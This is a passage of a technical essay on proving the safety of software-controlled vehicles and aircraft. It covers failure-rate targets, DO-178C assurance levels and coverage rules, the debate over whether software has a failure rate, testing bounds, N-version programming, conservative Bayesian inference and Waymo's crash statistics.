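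| Rate per hour | Events per year, US driving | Events per year, airlines worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 110,000 | 80 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 11,000 | 8 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 | 0.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 110 | 0.08 |

If every American vehicle exactly met the EU's indicative figure, about 11,000 people would die each year, compared with 37,461 in 2016. Mobileye's target would allow about 110 deaths a year.

A million cars of one model, each driven 300 hours a year for 15 years, accumulate 4.5 billion hours. If hardware failures cause unintended full braking at the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 45. An airliner type that flies 200 million hours would have an expected 0.2 occurrences of a failure condition at the catastrophic limit, so it would probably never have one.

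Most of the 45 cars will have nobody close behind, and a collision usually kills far fewer people than an airliner crash, so the looser limit is easier to justify than it appears from the totals. Large fleets also make limits easier to check. The million cars would have about three of these failures in their first year, or about 30 if the rate were ten times too high. Manufacturers would still have to learn of each event and identify its cause.

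### What an average can hide

Suppose human drivers kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians in 100 million driving hours, and automated cars kill one occupant and four pedestrians in the same time. Total deaths fall by half, and the automated cars are well within the EU's indicative figure. But twice as many pedestrians die, even though they gain nothing from the technology that puts them at risk.

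Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, call this risk transfer and argue that an average cannot justify it. They worry most about vulnerable groups such as children, road workers and people with disabilities. In one example, they report that the San Francisco fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

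The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, so these numbers do not show that robotaxis behave worse there. But they are evidence of a harm that a death rate can easily miss, because a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine has not crashed, and it is hard to prove that the delay killed someone.

Negligence is a separate objection. One manufacturer had to recall driving software that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. A good average record does not excuse a human driver who kills someone by rolling through a stop sign, and Koopman and Widen think it should not excuse a computer either. American regulators already take a somewhat similar approach, ordering recalls for specific dangerous patterns of behavior without asking whether the vehicle is safer overall.

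Comparing automated cars with the average car can also make automated driving look safer than it is. New automated cars usually have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, so they could beat the average even if the automated driver was worse than a person driving the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustments. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a robotaxi that avoids dangerous roads can more easily beat the average.

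Defenders of statistical targets reply that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying automated cars once they are measurably safer than human drivers, even by 10%, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect. If all American driving became 10% safer, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year at the 2016 rate. The people saved would be as real as the victims of a software error, although nobody could identify them.

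This reply is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it does not justify using the average alone, because a manufacturer can often correct a pattern such as rolling through stop signs without giving up the other benefits. Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but treat this as one of several conditions.

The EU rules already combine the two approaches. Alongside the indicative death rate, the European Commission requires automated vehicles to obey traffic law and forbids them to put occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside. Regulators could also set a separate limit for pedestrians, but it would be even harder to check. At a fifth of the EU figure, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ pedestrian deaths per hour, the 1,500 shuttles in the earlier example would be expected to kill one pedestrian in about 11 years. Regulators would have to rely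 on injuries and minor crashes, which are more common, but Koopman and Widen caution that nobody yet knows how well these predict deaths.

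## Why software is given an assurance level and not a failure rate

BMW's engineers leave software bugs out of their risk calculation and rely on prescribed development methods to prevent them. Aircraft engineers similarly give a display's power supply a failure rate but give the display's software a development assurance level, a grade from A to E that determines how rigorously a company must develop and check it.

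The reasoning has five steps:

1. Software does not wear out.
2. A program that starts in the same state and receives the same input always produces the same output.
3. When software fails, the cause is therefore an error that somebody made in the requirements, the design or the code.
4. No accepted method predicts, from the code or the development process, how often such errors will cause failures.
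5. Authorities should therefore demand rigorous development instead of a failure rate.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They think the only honest figure for software's reliability is 1 or 0, because software does not suffer from corrosion, fatigue or variations in manufacturing. Counting the errors in a program would not give a failure rate either, because an error may cause a failure every day or never, depending on whether the conditions that trigger it arise.

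DO-178C (2011), from the American standards body RTCA, is the main standard for airliner software. It gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods did not provide "results in which confidence can be placed."

Engineers would not need a prediction if they could test every case. The FAA notes that engineers traditionally found design errors through exhaustive testing, but it considers such testing impossible or impractical for complex systems. Two 32-bit inputs alone have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second.

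Software errors can still appear in a fault tree, but without a probability. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020), guidance for companies that launch spacecraft, explains that a software fault tree is not quantitative because of "software's non-probabilistic nature." In one example, the tree for a rocket engine that will not shut down includes a software error alongside a jammed valve and an operator's mistake. Engineers use these trees to choose safeguards, such as a separate program that checks whether the shutdown routine has run.

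Leaving software out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a failure rate of zero. In the FAA's worked example for airliners, the hardware failures add up to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. If a software error caused the same failure condition once in ten million hours, the true rate would be over a hundred times higher than the calculated one.

### From severity class to level

The level depends on the worst failure condition that an error could cause. The table shows how the levels correspond to the severity classes and what DO-178C requires for each. An objective is something the company has to show, for example that the code complies with its requirements. If an objective is "with independence", someone other than the author has to do the check.

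| Severity class | Level | Objectives | With independence | Code that tests must exercise | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No requirement | 10⁻³ |
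| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 | No requirement | None |

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the assurance level and the maximum failure rate are in the same row only because both depend on severity.

The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. At level D, a company mainly has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. At level C, it also has to check the detailed design and the code.

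Level A has only nine more objectives than level C. Six concern whether the requirements, design and code suit the computer that will run the software and whether engineers can verify them. Two require tests to cover the code more thoroughly. The last requires engineers to examine any machine code added by the compiler that they cannot trace to a line of source code.

The larger difference is who does the checking. At level C, programmers may confirm that their own code meets the detailed requirements. At level A, someone else must do it, which reduces the chance that the checker will misread a requirement in the same way the programmer did.

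### What the coverage rules can catch

Suppose display software has to warn the pilots if two attitude readings disagree while both sensors are working, or if the routine that compares them has failed:

warn if (readings disagree AND sensors working) OR routine failed

Suppose also that the programmer types OR instead of AND. The table shows five possible tests.

| Test | Readings disagree | Sensors working | Routine failed | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
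|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No warning | Warning |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No warning | Warning |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| 5 | No | No | No | No warning | No warning |

Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Test 1 is enough because it triggers the warning, but it does not reveal the mistake. Level B requires each decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. Tests 1 and 5 achieve this but do not reveal the mistake either.

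Level A requires "modified condition/decision coverage," which means the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For example, tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the readings disagree. The rule makes tests 2 and 3 necessary whether the programmer typed AND or OR, and both tests reveal the mistake. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but the rule can require as few as 11 tests.

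Engineers write these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run, so a careful team might include test 2 at level C as well. Even full coverage does not show whether a requirement is wrong or missing. If the pilots also needed a warning when both displays froze and nobody had written that down, the program could pass every test without giving one.

### Sharing a catastrophic failure condition

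ARP4754A allows levels below A for functions that contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, if the catastrophe can happen only when two or more independent functions go wrong together. A company can then develop either one of these functions to level A or two of them to level B. Any other functions involved must meet at least level C, and each function must also meet the level that its own worst effect requires.

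Wrong attitude readings on both primary displays are catastrophic whatever the standby shows. If both primary displays run the same software, one error could affect both, so that software needs level A. The standby could have level C software, provided another company developed it separately and its failure would be no worse than major.

ARP4754A considers two kinds of independence. The two functions should have different requirements, so that one wrong requirement cannot affect both, and different designs, so that one programming mistake cannot affect both. The exchange of one level A function for two level B functions is not based on a calculation, because engineers cannot multiply assurance levels as they can multiply the failure probabilities of two independent hardware channels.

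Experiments suggest that separate development helps less than full independence would. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected by chance. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that taking the majority output of three programs would still be five to nine times as reliable as using one. Because all the programmers had the same requirements, the experiment did not test the protection gained by using two different functions.

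Regulators have disagreed about how far to trust development assurance alone. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all of an airplane's flight controls. EASA had set out this position in a draft that it never formally issued, and in 2022 it was still trying to reach a common position with the FAA.

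### Whether deterministic software can have a failure rate

The first three steps of the argument are sound, but they do not show that software has no failure probability. A program may respond to each input in a fixed way while the inputs arrive unpredictably. Tudor wrote in a mailing-list debate that the environment is random and the software is not. Littlewood (2015) replied "Exactly" in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, and he regards this randomness as the main source of the uncertainty.

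Take the earlier example of display software that blanks the screen past a certain angle of bank, and suppose the angle is 60 degrees. If airliners bank that steeply once in ten million flight hours, the software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a training airplane does it ten times an hour, the same software fails ten times an hour. Pai gives the general formula, in which the probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs that the program handles wrongly:

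P(failure) = sum of P(input) over every input that produces a wrong output

Pai uses the formula for learned components, but it applies to any deterministic program. The result depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each input and condition occurs in real use. An engineer therefore cannot quote a failure rate for software without saying where and how people will use it.

The first Ariane 5 rocket is the standard example of a changed profile. Its developers reused navigation software from Ariane 4, including a function that Ariane 5 did not need. Ariane 5 reached a horizontal velocity that the software could not handle, and in June 1996 the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight. According to the FAA's launch guidance, the developers had expected any fault to be a random hardware failure, which a backup unit would cover. The backup had the same flaw, and both units shut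 down at almost the same time.

Daniels and Tudor object that statistical models of software usually assume a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with the same chance of success each time, like tosses of a coin. In one of their counterexamples, a program that counts its own runs succeeds 65,535 times and is then certain to fail because the counter overflows. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February runs perfectly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and fails the next day. They also doubt that a million copies running for one hour each can reveal as much as one copy running for a million hours.

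Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples do not meet the conditions for using such a model. Littlewood and Strigini also disputed the paper in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin is right about the mathematics. If the counter restarts on every flight, for example, an engineer can treat a whole flight as one trial. But Daniels and Tudor have a good practical point, because an engineer who does not know the counter exists cannot tell whether the conditions hold.

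The leap-day program also shows why even a true failure rate could be misleading in a fault tree. If the program fails once every four years, its average rate is one failure in 35,064 hours, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. For two displays running this software, an AND gate would give a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ that both fail on a one-hour flight, just inside the catastrophic limit. But the displays would always fail together, on every airplane in the air.

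Something similar happened in February 2007 to twelve American F-22 fighters on their way from Hawaii to Japan. When they crossed the International Date Line, they lost their navigation and attitude displays and parts of their fuel and communication systems. They were refuelling at the time and were able to follow the tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini, was a response to the 10⁻⁹ requirement for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers often cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate before an airplane enters service. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complain that others use this difficulty to justify the existing method, which certifies software without any such proof. They would prefer regulators to admit that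 confidence is limited. Society could then decide openly whether to accept the risk, perhaps by setting a less strict requirement at first.

They also point out that even opponents of using probability are making a claim about it when they say one set of development practices is better than another, because they are claiming that it makes accidents less frequent.

### Why level A does not mean 10⁻⁹

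Under DO-178C, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate," and engineers cannot use rates based on levels in a safety assessment as they would use hardware failure rates. Level A and the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour both apply to catastrophic failure conditions, but this does not mean that level A software fails no more than once in a billion hours.

From level C to level A, the limit for the corresponding failure condition becomes 10,000 times stricter. DO-178C adds nine objectives and requires independence for 25 more objectives than at level C. These are sensible precautions, but nobody has shown that they make failures 10,000 times rarer. If an assurance level could be treated as a failure rate, two independent level B programs at 10⁻⁷ per hour each would have a joint failure rate on the order of 10⁻¹⁴ per hour, which no evidence could support.

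Littlewood and Strigini offer a better interpretation. Good development practice aims to remove every error, so following it is evidence that the software may be perfect, not that it fails at a particular rate above zero. Littlewood developed this idea of "possibly perfect" software with the computer scientist John Rushby. According to Daniels and Tudor, the two see it as a way to connect engineers' checks on software with the probabilities required of a system.

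The idea explains how development assurance could work without a measured failure rate. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that a program has no potentially catastrophic error, the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies. A hardware failure condition at the catastrophic limit has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a billion flight hours.

It is difficult to justify a 99% chance that a program is perfect. Even then, if an airplane had 100 such programs and their chances of being perfect were independent, the chance that at least one had a dangerous error would be 63%. The 99% also doesn't measure how often a faulty program would fail. "Perfect" has to mean free of dangerous behaviour, not just faithful to the written requirements, because the requirements may be wrong.

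### Integrity levels with numbers in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and car engineers adapted ISO 26262 from it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) and, unlike DO-178C, assigns a range of failure rates to each. For a system that operates continuously, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Each lower level allows ten times as many, up to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1.

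The numbers apply to the whole safety function, but engineers normally calculate only the contribution from random hardware failures. For systematic failures, they follow tables of techniques, which are recommended more strongly at higher levels. A SIL 4 system may therefore have a calculated failure rate for its hardware and a completed list of techniques for its software. The label alone does not show that the software fails less than once in a hundred million hours. Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagree about what following the techniques for a given SIL proves.

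The two standards do treat statistics differently. At SIL 4, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing, in which engineers test software with randomly chosen inputs that resemble real use. A table in an annex also shows how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify for each SIL. Daniels and Tudor think such tables encourage too much confidence in a good service history, although they accept that the statistical model may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs.

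Numerical requirements for systems with software have become stricter in the nuclear industry. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For a later reactor design, the limit was once in a billion, although methods of checking such claims had not improved to match.

### What the service record shows

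The best evidence for development assurance is that airliner software has rarely caused a crash. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. In nearly 30 years, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly.

That is an impressive record, but the last condition excludes a lot. Daniels and Tudor themselves call requirements the weak link, and they list crashes in which software did what its designers had specified:

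- In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed and ran off the end of the runway. The software had delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the airplane, until both main landing gear legs registered weight on the wheels.
- In São Paulo in 2007, the pilot of another A320 moved only one of the two thrust levers to reverse. The software required both to be at idle or reverse before it would deploy some of the equipment that slows the airplane.
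- In the two 737 MAX crashes, MCAS followed its requirements when it responded to a faulty sensor.

The FAA's launch guidance likewise lists deficient requirements as the largest single factor in software project failures. DO-178C can do little about this, because it starts from the requirements that system engineers give the software team. The wider process in ARP4754A is mainly where engineers check whether those requirements are right, so a level A program can correctly implement requirements that are unsafe.

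The record also leaves out events in which the airplane survived. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when it suddenly pitched up. Australian investigators found that one of its motion sensors had failed four years earlier and that the software had stopped using it. When a second sensor failed, an error in the software made it use the first sensor's bad readings again. The airplane climbed about 3,000 feet and lost so much speed that the stall warning sounded, but the pilots regained control and returned to Perth.

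In October 2008, a unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. The flight control software could filter out single spikes, but not two about 1.2 seconds apart. The software twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The investigators knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s. That gives a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though a single event is too few to establish a rate with any precision. The event does show that a deterministic design error can go years without causing a failure until a rare input triggers it.

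*Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message in the mailing-list debate, estimates from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computers as a whole on the A320 and similar airplanes have demonstrated a failure rate of roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is a very good result, but it is still ten times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition, and it took hundreds of millions of hours to establish.

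It is also hard to separate DO-178B's effect on safety from the effects of backup systems and pilots. No comparable fleet uses level C software for functions that need level A, so the record cannot show which objectives matter or whether the extra ones at level A are worth their cost.

Direct comparisons of methods are rare. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which researchers planted 48 errors in six automotive functions. Human reviewers, a commercial checking tool and a tool based on mathematical proof (formal methods) each found all 48. The formal tool, made by Tudor's company, also found an error that nobody had planted and took 60% to 80% less time. This suggests that proof can make checking faster and more thorough, but it does not show how many fewer failures would occur in flight. Littlewood and Strigini regret that nobody collects such evidence,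 including how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

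## What testing can show about rare software failures

Airliner computers have a good safety record over hundreds of millions of flight hours. But a manufacturer needs evidence of safety before the aircraft carries passengers, so that evidence would have to come from testing.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−λt). To reach 95% confidence, engineers rule out every rate at which a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate they cannot rule out is:

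exp(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ t ≈ 3 ÷ t

Engineers use the same bound for hardware parts with no recorded failures. The table shows the testing it requires.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit | 1,000 units in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
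| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing can provide evidence that software meets the limit for a major failure condition, and perhaps for a hazardous condition if the company can afford a thousand test rigs. Testing to the catastrophic limit in real time would take too long to be practical.

These are the best cases, because a single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/t to about 4.7/t. A program that only just meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would also probably fail the test, since it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three billion hours. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, 28 times lower than the test can demonstrate.

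### What the bound assumes

The test has to match the operational profile. If a dangerous situation comes up a tenth as often in the test as in service, the test is effectively a tenth as long for any failure that depends on that situation. Running many copies at once can make the mismatch worse. A thousand copies of the earlier leap-day program, run for 12.5 days in March, would pass the test for 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, although its average failure rate is nearly three times that.

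Testers also have to notice the failures. If they recognise only half of them, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/t. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct, usually in simulation, what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on the model they use.

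Simulation can also make the tests faster. A thousand emulators, each running at a hundred times real speed, could complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests more practical. However, the result then depends on whether the simulated world is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

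The bound applies only to the version that engineers tested. If they fix an error during testing, the hours before the fix no longer count directly toward the bound.

### Why debugging and prior belief do not close the gap

Two papers from 1993 examined possible ways around this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the airliner limit. They thought companies could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system. With ten copies, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years.

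Testing takes much less time for systems that rarely have to act, because the time needed depends on the number of inputs. If a system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might benefit from this, but a flight control computer does not, because it handles ten or more inputs per second. British nuclear guidance from the period assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and engineers can check that figure with about 30,000 failure-free tests.

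Another possible shortcut is a reliability-growth model. Engineers test a program, fix each error as it appears, and fit a curve to the improvement. They use the curve to predict the failure rate of the corrected program without retesting it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

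At ten inputs per second, the target for the ten-hour flight is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The curve reaches this target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd error would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that error alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve still holds at such low failure rates.

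Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that debugging slows down so much because errors that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that cause rare failures. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Such an error has a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would be 23 times the limit if its effect were catastrophic.

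Growth models also usually assume that every fix works, or that bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time afterwards, which brings back the original problem.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results. An assessor who starts with a particular kind of ignorance about the failure rate, and sees a program run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For example, a thousand hours without a failure would support a median time to failure of another thousand hours.

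Suppose a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but the company can test it for only a thousand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor must believe before the test that the program has a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. A test without failures raises this only to the required 50%.

A long record of success with similar projects might justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Using the formula also means treating the projects as alike, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

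Both papers conclude that engineers cannot demonstrate such low failure rates before a system enters service. That argument has held up better than some of its assumptions, such as the ten test copies. Butler and Finelli see a choice between accepting less strict requirements and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to keep the required rates and design systems that rely less on their software. They later complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They had proposed none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

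### Several versions of one program

If engineers cannot show that one program is reliable enough, they might run three programs by different teams and take the majority answer. This is N-version programming. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system runs once per second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two of them fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Over an hour, this adds up to:

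3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸

Without assuming that the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli put the hourly probability of failure between zero and about 1 in 100. (The upper end should be half that, because two versions have to fail together.) They also show that testing can disprove independence in unreliable programs but cannot confirm it in very reliable ones. If each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, hundreds of times more often than independence predicts, there is still a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a hundred years of testing.

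Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

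The versions were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result was far beyond that threshold.

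Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programmers forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain the shared faults.

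Two versions of a program can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when their programmers make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail on 1 input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000.

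Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's program was small, its acceptance test was too short, and the student programmers had followed no strict development process. In a later UCLA study with a stricter process, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

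Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted faults, while the reliability of a voting system depends on whether its versions fail at the same time. The team had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left little room for the versions to differ. Knight and Leveson's own versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the test cases in that experiment may have been unusually hard.

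Knight and Leveson's strongest reply to their critics is that a NASA-led team got the same result. The team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and rejected the hypothesis that separately written programs fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

The critics may still be right that a better process would lead to fewer shared failures. Both sides used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Even that limited conclusion was enough to undermine the practice of multiplying the failure rates of several versions, because anyone who does this has to show that the versions fail independently.

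Voting among groups of three versions reduced the average failure rate to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per input, roughly 17 times lower than for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 10⁻⁶.

Cost used to be the other objection to this method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models write programs cheaply. The lower cost makes larger experiments possible, but versions written by one model could easily contain the same mistakes, as the students' versions did.

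### Conservative Bayesian inference

A normal Bayesian analysis needs a prior that gives a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on assumptions that the assessor cannot justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to make one limited claim, such as "I am 90% confident that this program has no dangerous errors." Of all the priors that fit this claim, the assessor then uses the one that leads to the least confidence.

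In this case, the worst prior puts the other 10% on a failure rate just above the limit, because a program that fails so rarely is the hardest to expose. If θ is the prior confidence that the program has no dangerous errors and b is the limit, the confidence after t failure-free hours that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × exp(−bt)]

For example, if θ = 0.9, b = 10⁻⁷ per hour and the software has run for 7.5 million hours without failure, then exp(−0.75) is 0.47 and the confidence is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.047), or 95%. The zero-failure bound would require 30 million hours for the same confidence. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting claim.

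| Prior confidence in no dangerous errors | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁹ |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| 90% | 7.5 × 10⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁸ |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor who gives the program a 50% chance of being free of dangerous errors needs almost as much testing as one who uses no prior. If the assessor starts at 95%, no testing is necessary, so the case for the program's safety depends entirely on where the 95% came from. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching even 90% would require eight earlier projects, all free of dangerous errors.

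The assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is probably below some small figure above zero. That figure has to be lower than the limit, because if the two are equal, the worst-case prior puts all its probability at the limit and failure-free running adds no confidence. This kind of claim suits driverless cars better because their software sometimes fails. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests that include failures.

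The method is more useful for deciding how quickly to expand a fleet. With a prior confidence of 90%, a program that has run for t hours without failing has at least a 97% chance of running for another t hours without failing, and at least about a 93% chance of running for another 10t. A company could therefore start with a few vehicles and increase the total hours in steps, so that each stage provides evidence for the next. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this idea by Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping."

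The basic method is conservative only in its choice of prior. It assumes that each test is independent of the one before, although a car that misjudges one moment in fog may misjudge the next. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who tries to use a log cautiously can still become overconfident if the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger.

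### Driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

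Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo does not give an average speed with this figure. At an assumed 20 miles per hour, the total is about 13.6 million hours. It would be about 18 million hours at 15 miles per hour and 9 million at 30.

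Waymo compares its crash count with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance on similar streets. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
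| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Three serious crashes is a small count, but even its 95% upper limit, 7.75, is only 13% of the figure for human drivers. Fewer crashes injured pedestrians too, with 7 against an expected 93.

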